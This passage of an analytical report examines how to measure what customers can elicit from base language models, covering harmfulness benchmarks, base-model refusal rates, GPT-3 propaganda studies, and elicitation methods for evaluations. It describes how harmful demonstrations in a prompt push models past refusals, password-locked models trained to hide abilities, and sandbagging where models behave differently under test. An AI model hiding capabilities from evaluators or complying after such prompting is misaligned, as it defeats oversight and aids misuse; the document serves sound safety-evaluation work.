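With URIAL, whose examples include a refusal, LLaMA2-70B scored 1.22 for obedience, so it must have refused or sidestepped nearly every request. Its risk level still rose from 3.13 to 3.29, because a refusal gets the lowest mark only for obedience. A refusal can be completely clear and accurate, and it also scores well for depth if it explains its reasons. URIAL's refusals scored 3.77 for depth, compared with 3.65 for the harmful answers. URIAL lowered obedience and raised the risk level for all five models.

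So the average does not measure harm, and some of the paper's further claims depend on it alone. Wang and colleagues also tried the method in Chinese, German and French, and took average scores above 3 as confirmation that it works across languages, although a model that refuses nearly everything also scores above 3.

Reporting the scales separately helps only partly, because different sets of answers can produce the same averages. A model that averages 3 for obedience and 3 for detail may have given a middling answer to every question. It may instead have refused half the questions and given full, detailed instructions for the rest, which is worse. Or it may have complied without detail in half its answers and given detailed but harmless answers in the other half, which is hardly dangerous. An evaluator has to score quality only for answers that comply, and then average.

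The main finding holds despite the criticism, because the base models with harmful demonstrations beat the fine-tuned chat models on both obedience and detail, taken separately, in all five cases. The comparison somewhat favours the base models, since they were given three demonstrations and the fine-tuned models were given none.

Judged on obedience alone, the assumption looks even weaker than it does in the paper. With no demonstrations, LLaMA2-7B scored 3.93, against 3.92 for its fine-tuned chat version. The two larger LLaMA2 models also scored higher than their chat versions, though the Baichuan and InternLM models scored lower than theirs. The three plain pairs produced the highest obedience scores of any method for every model. Without demonstrations, poor instruction-following mainly made the models' answers thin, with scores around 2 for both depth and detail. A few demonstrations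 corrected much of that.

It is harder to tell whether the fuller answers were any good. GPT-4 judged their factual accuracy by reading them, and nobody tried out a procedure or ran the malware. The team refined the judging instructions until people approved of 87.5 per cent of GPT-4's explanations, which shows that the explanations seemed reasonable. The risk level was 4.30 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, 4.15 for the 13-billion and 4.20 for the 70-billion. The paper infers that risk does not vary much with size, but the result suggests that GPT-4 was responding to presentation. A model ten times as large normally knows a good deal more, and a test that cannot detect the difference is probably not measuring knowledge that would matter to an expert criminal.

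The 2026 paper *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* supports the same conclusion. It used one automatic judge to decide whether fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests and another to decide whether their output was harmful. Models generally complied more often than they produced harmful output, because they often gave safe answers without refusing. For the smallest model, which had a billion parameters, compliance rose during training while harmfulness fell. The paper suggests that the judges may misclassify small models' less coherent answers, which would be a problem for any test of a badly prompted base model.

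Wang and colleagues ran the models on their own machine with eight data-centre chips. Their method changes only the prompt, so it would work equally well through an unfiltered completions endpoint, and the customer would not need such a machine.

### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests even though nobody has trained them to. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and the first LLaMA with 7 billion. They always took the most likely token and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase like "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average the base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful requests, and the chat versions refused 90 per cent. Both refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests.

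Qwen and Gemma may have refused because ChatGPT's refusals had spread across the web and into their training data. This cannot explain why the first LLaMA refused about half the time, because its web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its refusals were short and blunt, and when the researchers pushed it towards refusing more, it often said it did not understand or could not help. The researchers call these "incompetent refusals".

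Kissane and colleagues also computed the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. Adding that difference while the base model generated text raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 per cent, and removing it from Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated refusals. A difference computed from the chat version also worked in the base version, which suggests that post-training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had. API customers cannot measure or change a model's internal activity in this way.

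In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that these were base models. Others pointed out that Qwen2's developers had included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data, and that Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. The researchers accepted this as a limitation. One participant then tried Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, and found that it refused 13 per cent of harmful requests. With a preamble describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent.

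The jump from 13 to 100 per cent fits the view that a base model uses its prompt as evidence about the document it is continuing. In ordinary text, people called assistants do refuse outrageous requests, and a commenter remarked that a base model would portray a henchman as having fewer scruples. On this view, the model predicts what the character in the text would do next and has no refusal policy of its own. The customer chooses the character. This may also explain why LLaMA2-7B complied so readily in the 240-question test, where the prompt marked a query and an answer but mentioned no assistant, though that test also used different questions.

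Newer base models differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 such requests directly to three of them. Qwen's refused 97.5 per cent, LLaMA's 47.5 and Ministral's 29.5, and all three rates rose after post-training. The paper attributes the base models' refusals to developers now building safety into pretraining, by filtering the data or adding examples of safe behaviour. Post-training does not guarantee refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral's official instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter model complied with about 70 per cent of clearly harmful requests. The two papers used different requests, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap between Qwen's base model and Mistral's post-trained one is wide enough that a developer cannot infer from the label "base" or "instruct" how often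 a model will refuse.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against a model from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent by changing its training data. They scored web text for safety, had another model rewrite harmful passages to explain the dangers, and turned the worst material into dialogues in which somebody declines a request. For variety, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" in these dialogues with assorted names and occupations, which should also make refusal depend less on the presence of an assistant. The model has only 1.7 billion parameters, and it became somewhat too ready to refuse harmless requests.

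None of these refusal rates is a good estimate of how often a model will refuse a determined customer. Most come from plain requests, and a customer can add demonstrations to the prompt. A customer can also repeat the same request until the model doesn't refuse, though the answer may be useless. Refusals in a base model will still stop careless or half-hearted misuse, and they have little downside for the developer.

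### Extremist text and disinformation from GPT-3

Researchers began testing GPT-3 for harmful uses soon after OpenAI opened its API in 2020. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) report that GPT-3, which they used through OpenAI's programme for academics, needed only a short prompt to write extremist manifestos. The year before, their centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute had to train GPT-2 on existing manifestos for 10 to 12 hours to make it write new ones, and everything it wrote afterwards sounded like a manifesto.

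Without examples, GPT-3 answered questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a secret cabal, neutrally and mostly correctly. After three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view, it answered the same questions as a believer would. McGuffie and Newhouse also obtained imitation neo-Nazi forum threads with several distinct voices, manifestos for various ideologies, and antisemitic comments in Russian, which were understandable but less grammatical than the English output. They took every published sample from the first or second attempt rather than choosing the best of many.

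This establishes compliance, at least for GPT-3 as OpenAI served it in 2020. The evidence for quality is that two specialists judged the texts would pass in such communities. No extremists or ordinary readers saw them. The paper bases its claims about radicalisation on features of the texts that other researchers have linked to it, such as a strong group identity, and McGuffie and Newhouse called for a survey to test whether the material was believable and effective. They also described OpenAI's preventive measures as strong and worried more about unregulated copies of the model. Open-weight base models that companies host without review are fairly close to such copies.

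*Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested GPT-3 on six disinformation tasks. OpenAI had given CSET free access to the model. GPT-3 was best at producing many short messages on a theme such as climate-change denial, which took little human involvement. It rewrote news articles to suit a new point of view reasonably well, though CSET tested this on a small scale. It easily imitated the style of QAnon's messages, but CSET could not tell how followers would react. It also did well at turning a headline into a longer story, but became consistent at this only after fine-tuning, which customers cannot do by prompting. A person working with the model took only minutes to produce credible messages aimed at particular religious or ethnic groups.

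The sixth task was persuasion, and for this one CSET did survey readers. After people had seen five short messages, written by GPT-3 and selected by humans, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* gives the sample as 1,171 Americans. The size of the effect is unclear, since a doubling could be a rise from 10 to 20 per cent or from 40 to 80. The result also reflects the human selection, and CSET calls the arrangement a human-machine team. It concluded that GPT-3 would help people who run disinformation campaigns without replacing all of them.

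### Whether the propaganda persuaded anyone

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes the most careful of the GPT-3 experiments. The researchers used davinci, the largest of the original base models, so the results apply directly to prompting a base model. They collected six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. For each article's topic, they had GPT-3 write three articles, prompting it with a sentence or two stating the point and a few propaganda articles on other subjects. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything. The opinions given without reading served as the baseline.

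| What people had read on the topic | Share agreeing with the article's main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without 2 that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt, best of three per topic | 52.7% |

With hardly any human effort, GPT-3's articles had about five sixths of the effect of the original propaganda. Discarding two failed articles, or having a fluent English speaker tidy up the prompt, reduced the difference enough that it was no longer statistically significant.

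The last row deserves less weight than it usually gets. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to identify the best article on each topic, whereas a propagandist would have to choose before publishing, by guesswork or with a test audience. The highest of three measured scores is also likely to be high partly by luck, and the original propaganda, with only one article per topic, had no such advantage. The finding that GPT-3 could roughly match the real campaigns is sound, but the claim that it could surpass them is much less certain.

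People gave their opinions in the same survey in which they read the articles, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted. People may also have been easy to persuade on these topics. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border, and most Americans have no settled view on that. People do have settled views on immigration, and *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* found that no set of AI-written news stories changed readers' attitudes to it, although readers found the stories credible. Goldstein and colleagues suggest testing how the effect varies with what readers already know.

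Studies find small differences in how well people recognise false claims written by humans and by language models. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged tweets as true or false. Their recognition score for false tweets was 0.92 when humans had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had. The gap is statistically reliable but too small to make much difference to a campaign. GPT-3 produced text about as deceptive as a person's, at a far lower cost per item.

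That saving would be uplift if real propagandists made use of it, but surveys of readers cannot show whether they do. *Generative propaganda* provides more direct evidence. It studied DC Weekly, a website belonging to a state-backed disinformation campaign, before and after its operators adopted AI tools. The tools helped them publish more articles on a wider range of subjects, although a change of staff or budget at the same time could explain part of the increase, since the paper compares only one site's earlier and later output. Still, it provides evidence about people with a harmful aim and the tools they chose, which none of the experiments with base models do.

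More text helps a propagandist only if it reaches readers. CSET therefore recommended targeting a campaign's infrastructure, such as fake accounts, rather than trying to work out who or what wrote each message. A base model does not supply the accounts, but it writes in as many voices as the customer wants, which makes a network of fake accounts harder to recognise by its style.

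## How to test what users could get from the model

McGuffie and Newhouse got extremist manifestos from GPT-3 in one or two attempts, while the experts OpenAI recruited could do little with GPT-4's base model. Both results depended on what the testers knew about prompting as well as on the model. Before a launch, a developer needs to know what customers more skilled or more patient than its own staff could obtain. Finding out requires getting the model to perform as well as it can, which evaluators call elicitation.

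*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) gives definitions that fit the problem well. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from a developer who does not know which prompts bring it out. Possession covers what people could get by misusing an API but excludes what further training could add.

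Good results under one reasonable prompt prove that a model has a capability, but no number of failures proves that it doesn't, because someone may find a better prompt. A negative result shows only that the testers' effort was not enough, so they have to report how much effort they made, and they should make at least as much as they expect from users.

### The harm, the actor and the tasks

Testers should start by writing down the harm they are worried about and who would commit it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets a threshold specific enough to test. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The framework defines novices as people with a basic relevant technical background. With a vaguer question,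 such as whether the model could help terrorists, testers would not know whether to write the prompts as a chemist would or as a teenager would.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. Subject knowledge probably helps in two ways with a base model. An expert's wording tends to get a more expert continuation, and an expert can pick the correct answer out of a hundred outputs. So testers simulating a novice in chemistry should not let a chemist choose the best output.

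A novice can copy a good prompt, so testers should develop prompts with the skill of the best person likely to publish one. But they should check the answers only as well as the individual user could.

For many harms, nobody can responsibly test the harmful task itself, so testers use harmless tasks that need the same skills. For malware, a task might be to break into a practice program on a sealed machine. For laboratory work, it might be to find the mistake in the protocol for a harmless experiment. Testers need a way to check the answer that does not depend on how convincing it looks. Wang and colleagues had no such check for their 240 harmful questions.

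The solutions should also not be on the web, since a base model may recite them. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recommends filtering solutions out of the training data. It advises evaluators who suspect memorisation to collect specific evidence, such as long verbatim passages, before they discard a high score.

The test set should range from very easy tasks to very hard ones. METR expects the success rate to fall from near 100 per cent on the easiest tasks towards zero on the hardest. If a model fails the easy ones, the elicitation is probably at fault. With a base model, it makes sense to add some harmless questions that the model can surely answer, in the same format as the rest. If it gets those wrong, the prompt is broken and the other scores are poor evidence of what the model can do.

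### A budget that matches the actor

Money hardly limits how many answers an actor can sample from a small base model. At davinci-002's old price, $200 bought about 66,000 attempts, each with a prompt as long as URIAL's and a 500-token answer. Checking the answers limits the actor more, since a novice can read perhaps a few hundred descriptions of a laboratory procedure. The budget should therefore specify how many answers the actor can check, as well as the money, the number of samples and the hours spent on prompts.

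A test with too small a budget can badly underestimate what users could get from the model. According to the AI Security Institute, research has found that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. METR hopes that a small, experienced team can do the elicitation it recommends within a month, but outside evaluators often get much less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside evaluators who had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 could not put a confident upper limit on its abilities, because small changes to the software around the model were still bringing large improvements and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

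### Prompts developed on one set and scored on another

When testers try many prompts and report the best score, that score is partly luck. For example, if 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 10 per cent and each is tried on the same 50 tasks, the best will typically score about 18 per cent. Zhao and colleagues' search for good demonstrations had this problem. Testers can avoid it by developing prompts on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

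METR advises evaluators to run the development tasks, read the failures, fix the most important causes and repeat until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. It distinguishes spurious failures, which have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, from real ones, which have no obvious fix. Evaluators should correct spurious failures even on the test set, either by repairing the run or by counting it as a success. They should try to overcome real failures during development, but leave them uncorrected in the final score. If a fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others, evaluators may either correct the failure at test time or try to solve it during development and accept any failures that remain.

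METR counts formatting errors and ethical refusals as spurious failures. If a base model gives the correct answer and then invents three more questions, the failure is spurious, and a stop sequence fixes it. Misunderstanding a difficult technical idea is a real failure. By METR's rule of thumb, an attentive person without subject knowledge could spot and correct a spurious failure, and it keeps recurring in the same direction.

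The distinction is less clear for base models than for the chat-style agents METR had in mind. If a prompt reads like a beginner's forum post, a good text predictor should continue it with a beginner's mistakes, which testers can't distinguish from ignorance. Testers should count a wrong answer as a real failure only if it persists when they present the task as several different kinds of document, such as a textbook solution, an expert's notes or an exchange between specialists.

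METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It also warned that the score can be too low, because some fixable limitations never show up as identifiable failures, or too high, because evaluators can wrongly excuse real failures as spurious.

Scores on separate test tasks can also underestimate what a user with a single goal can get from the model. This user can keep adjusting the prompt on that one task and doesn't need it to work on anything else. The score will be too low for this user if they can check the result, as with code that either runs or doesn't. Testers can cover this case by choosing a few tasks and using the whole prompting budget on each.

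### Why a low score needs a comparison

Testing a base model alongside a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, can reveal a gap that the base model's score alone would not. Suppose the base model completes 4 of 100 tasks with the best prompt, and the helpful-only version completes 40. The base model may lack the knowledge needed for the other 36, but it may also have misread the format, or it may solve those tasks only once in fifty attempts.

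Testers can read the failed outputs to see how many were not attempts at the task, and sample each task hundreds of times to find rare successes. They can also put the helpful-only model's successful answers to the development tasks in the base model's prompt as demonstrations. If the score then rises from 4 to 30, the low score mostly reflected weak prompting. If nothing helps, the missing ability probably came from post-training, and customers who can only write prompts are unlikely to get it, though those who can also buy fine-tuning might.

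Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators access to helpful-only models, with safety filters switched off, so that they can estimate the upper limit of a model's dangerous capabilities. This estimate can be too low because a base model can outperform its post-trained versions, as it did in experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Yue and colleagues. Testers should therefore run both the base model and the helpful-only model and report the higher score.

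When comparing a base model with a chat model, it is better to keep the tasks, the scoring and the hours of prompt development the same, but let the wording of the prompts differ. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes both proper elicitation and consistent testing protocols among the things that make an assessment valid, and these can conflict when one of the models is a base model. Sending the same chat-style question to both models is consistent, but it puts the base model at a disadvantage.

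### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

A developer could use fine-tuning to check whether its prompts have missed any abilities, but only if fine-tuning reliably brings out the ones they miss. Real examples of missed abilities are scarce, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They took pretrained models with 7 billion parameters and trained them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with a billion parameters. The tasks included programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code and multiple-choice exam questions. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

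For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one category of mathematics problems also restored performance on the others, and in some cases it unlocked abilities hidden behind a different password.

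Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, often left the locked models far below their true ability, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that the same problem weakened a safety test of Claude 3, in which Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell good answers from bad but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it seldom produced a correct answer to reward.

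Fine-tuning on a handful of examples may not be enough, despite the success with one demonstration. Greenblatt and colleagues had deliberately trained the good behaviour into their models, and they acknowledge that it may have been unusually easy to bring back. In experiments with tiny models, those that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it later. With an ordinary base model, Zhao and colleagues needed far more examples to reach the same score by fine-tuning than by prompting. A lightly fine-tuned version can therefore perform worse than a well-prompted base model, which makes it useless as an upper comparison.

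The experiment does not show how much prompting could have recovered. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are poorly suited to that question because they did nothing special to make the models resist clever prompts. For the multiple-choice questions, they trained the models to answer badly even when the prompt included a correct worked example, so that the most obvious prompting method would fail.

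*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) tested prompting on ordinary password-locked models and on a tougher kind based on circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing. Prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on programming, only fine-tuning recovered it from the tougher models. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

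Hidden abilities are probably easier to draw out of base models, since developers don't normally train them to conceal anything. Their abilities stay hidden mostly because nobody has yet written a document that calls for them. The difficulty with the tougher programming models is therefore a poor reason to expect that customers won't be able to use a base model's hidden abilities.

### What zero successes establish

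Suppose testers draw 300 samples and none succeeds. If each sample succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. If all n attempts fail, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

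A user can still obtain the behaviour when its success rate is below that bound. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, a test of 300 attempts misses the behaviour with probability 0.995^300, or 22 per cent. A user who makes 1,000 attempts gets at least one success with probability 1 − 0.995^1000, which is more than 99 per cent.

Testers can also start from the number of attempts a user might make. To be 95 per cent confident that a user with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5 per cent chance of success, testers must show that p is below about 0.005 per cent. That takes about 58,400 failures without a success, or about 58 for each attempt the user might make. At davinci-002's old price, generating that many 500-token answers would cost about 60 dollars, plus the charge for the prompts. But a person would need more than 1,100 hours to read them, so the testers need an automatic check.

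Automatic checks miss some successes, which raises the upper bound on the success rate. If a check recognises only 80 per cent of successes, 300 apparent failures give an upper bound of about 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Testers can measure what share of successes their check misses by adding known successes to the outputs.

The user also has to recognise a successful answer. If the true success rate is 0.5 per cent, a novice who can properly follow up only 20 answers, chosen more or less at random, has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one success.

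Assuming that attempts are independent and share one success rate causes more trouble. Suppose the 300 samples came from 30 prompts with ten samples each. One prompt succeeds 15 per cent of the time and the others never do, so the average rate is 0.5 per cent. The testers have a 20 per cent chance of seeing no successes. Once the good prompt becomes known, a user with 20 attempts has a 96 per cent chance of success. The 1 per cent bound applies only to the average over the prompts tested. Ten failures on a single prompt leave an upper bound of 26 per cent for that prompt, and the test sets no bound for prompts nobody tried. Similarly, three samples on each of 100 tasks give little information about any one task.

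A sensible design uses a few samples per prompt during development to find promising prompts, then draws most of its samples from the best few. The final report should give an interval for the success rate even when some samples succeed. Three successes in 300 samples, for example, are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent.

### What official rules and developers' frameworks require

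The most detailed official rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and to minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and test the model with tools and software equivalent to those it will probably have in use. The Code's examples of suitable methods include prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

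Evaluation teams should get versions of the model with the fewest safety measures, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They should also get a budget for finding refusals and software bugs that artificially lower the scores. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. It does not quantify the effort expected from misuse actors, although its rules against the theft of model weights define one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros.

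Neither the Code's appendix on evaluations nor its glossary mentions base checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from before post-training, but the Code seems to cover them anyway. For risk assessment, the Code's term "model" includes the most advanced versions and their counterparts with limited or no safety measures. A base checkpoint fits that description, and unlike a helpful-only version, it always exists. If a developer wants to sell access to the base model, testing only the helpful-only version would also fail to match the expected use.

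The Code lets companies skip independent external evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, and a developer might try to use this exemption for a base model. One condition is that the model scores no higher on quick benchmarks, which a badly prompted base model will easily meet. Another is that there are no known differences, including in safety measures, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. A company could hardly claim to meet the second condition by comparing a base model with a chat version that refuses harmful requests.

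The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company that hosts another developer's mid-sized base model probably falls outside that chapter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying legal obligations took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers did so a year later.

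The developers' own frameworks are less specific. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists full capability elicitation, the intention not to underestimate a model in testing, among their shared elements. OpenAI promises in its framework to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. The framework's thresholds refer to "the model", which is broad enough to include a base model, but they don't tell testers how to prompt one.

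OpenAI also plans for sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use. The company would either find an elicitation method that overcomes this or use a conservative upper estimate. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, which makes the problem more pressing. A base model could produce a similar effect without intending to deceive. If the prompt looks like a school exam, the most likely continuation may be a pupil's answer.

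Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about their tests with the Code's requirements. According to one entry, a developer used flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Five attempts are better than one, but if all five fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the model's success rate per attempt at that task is still 45 per cent. A customer with a completions endpoint can easily make hundreds of attempts.

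### Signs of a poor test

People judging a release often see only a short summary of the developer's tests. If the summary describes only one prompt format, the scores may reflect the format more than the model. For example, Pythia seldom refused without a preamble about a polite assistant, but always refused with one. Sampling only one answer per question at temperature zero is also a bad sign, because it measures only what the model does most readily.

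OpenAI's footnote about GPT-4's base model also omits any measure of the experts' effort and any base-model results to compare with those of the early instruction-following version. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether the experts had reached the limits of the model or of their own prompts.

METR recommends that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that another team then try to do so. This check takes little work for a base model, because the developer can give the same tasks and endpoint to a few people who are good at prompting and have not seen the first team's work. If their scores are much higher after a week, the first team's scores were limited by its prompting.

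## Deciding which capabilities count as released

Tests give a developer success rates for particular prompts, which someone must then use to list the capabilities that the release would give customers. That list can't be limited to what the model did in the developer's own demonstrations, because customers can try any other prompt they can afford. A capability is therefore effectively released if users can obtain the behaviour through the access given at a cost they can afford, whether or not the developer has seen it.

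The definition concerns what customers can do, so a developer that tested carefully and missed a capability has still released it, though the developer may deserve no criticism. The definition excludes whatever the user supplies. If someone pastes a finished program into the prompt and the model copies it out, the model has added nothing. Greenblatt and colleagues excluded a dictionary from a translation prompt for the same reason.

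### Budget, success rate, safeguards and known methods

Four variables determine what belongs on the list: the user's budget B, the success rate q that the user needs, the safeguards S in force, and the set M of prompting methods known at the time. A capability is released if, for at least one method m in M,

P(success | m, S, B) ≥ q

The budget covers everything the user does to get a result, including drawing many samples and choosing among them. A bigger budget or a newly published method can only add capabilities to the list, and a higher required success rate or an extra safeguard can only remove them.

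The success rate a user needs depends on the consequences of a failure. A spammer can throw away four bad messages out of five. Someone who follows a ten-step procedure and can't check the steps needs all ten to be right. If the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

One user can obtain a capability from a model that another user of the same model does not, as tests on school mathematics show. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave the word problems of GSM8K to PaLM, a base model from Google with 540 billion parameters. When they asked for the answer directly, PaLM got 12.5 per cent right. When they began its answer with the words "Let's think step by step", it got 43.0 per cent. They then sampled 40 such solutions to each problem and took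 the most common final number, which raised the score to 70.1 per cent. This kind of voting needs no answer key, but it gives the right answer only when the correct number comes up more often than any other.

Suppose a company had sold access to PaLM at davinci-002's old price of $2 per million tokens, that a solution takes 200 tokens, and that users need 60 per cent of the answers to be right. A tutoring business has a million problems and $1,000. It can afford one solution to each problem, for about $400, but only 43 per cent of the answers will be right. Buying 40 solutions to each would raise that to 70 per cent but cost about $16,000. A parent with ten problems can buy 40 solutions to each for about 16 cents. Only the parent has the capability, because it depends on the budget per task. Someone with a single harmful goal is in the same position as the parent, since they can spend their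 whole budget on one task.

If users needed only 40 per cent accuracy, both would have the capability. If nobody had yet thought of asking the model to work in steps, one answer to each problem would be right an eighth of the time. A developer that published this score would have told its customers, in good faith, that the model could hardly do school mathematics.

### Why careful use by the developer is not enough

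A developer that knows of a dangerous way to prompt its model gains little protection by never using it. Some alignment researchers explained why in 2023, when discussing text predictors far more capable than today's. They expected other companies to copy the leading developer's way of building a model, since few would risk a large sum on an untested training method. But companies don't have the same reason to copy its prompts, because trying a new prompt costs far less than training a model. Someone on the developer's own team might also try a risky prompt out of curiosity.

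The difference in cost is also enormous for ordinary base models, since a continuation from davinci-002 cost a fraction of a cent. In 2023 the main worry was that a very strong predictor might imitate a hostile superintelligence. That danger is more speculative than fraud or malware, but the argument from cost applies to both kinds of danger.

Most customers never try anything strange, but a release has many customers. If each of 20,000 customers has a one in 10,000 chance of stumbling on a harmful prompt, the chance that at least one finds it is 86 per cent. That person can then post it for the others to copy. A developer deciding on a release therefore has to plan for the most inventive customer it will have, unless it restricts access.

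### How the list grows while the weights stay the same

In January 2022, about a year and a half after OpenAI opened its API, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* described a way to get much better answers from models of this kind. Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, as people had done before, but wrote out the reasoning in each example before the answer. The model then wrote out its own reasoning for the new problem. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues found that the single phrase "Let's think step by step" had much of the same effect without any examples.

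The two papers report these scores, in per cent, on GSM8K and on an easier set of arithmetic problems called MultiArith:

| Model | Post-training | Test | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | None | MultiArith, no examples | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | None | MultiArith, eight examples | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| PaLM 540B | None | GSM8K, no examples | 12.5 | 43.0 |
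| PaLM 540B | None | GSM8K, eight examples | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction training | MultiArith, no examples | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction training | GSM8K, eight examples | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex | Not stated | GSM8K, eight examples | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The main results of Kojima and colleagues come from text-davinci-002, which is not a base model. Their results for davinci, the original GPT-3, matter more for a release decision. They used it through OpenAI's API in April and May 2022, nearly two years after the launch, and the new kind of example raised its score more than fivefold. Customers had been able to send such a prompt since 2020, but most did not know it was worth sending.

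The method works because the reasoning becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a correct intermediate result makes a correct answer more likely. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations on LaMDA, another Google model. LaMDA scored 6.5 per cent on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3 per cent with reasoning. It scored only 6.4 per cent when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, to give it extra computation, and 6.1 per cent when it wrote the reasoning after the answer.

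A developer could easily have tested for this and missed it. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 4.1 per cent on GSM8K with reasoning and 4.9 per cent without, so a trial on a small model would have suggested that the method was useless. Results can also depend on who writes the prompt. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them could not write a prompt that worked, despite their best efforts, but a third wrote one that let the model do the task perfectly.

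It is also hard to say when a method becomes known. Kojima and colleagues mention that other researchers had used a similar phrase in 2021 without measuring its effect across a range of tasks. A customer who had read that work, or who had thought of the idea independently, had the capability before any published result gave the developer reason to expect it.

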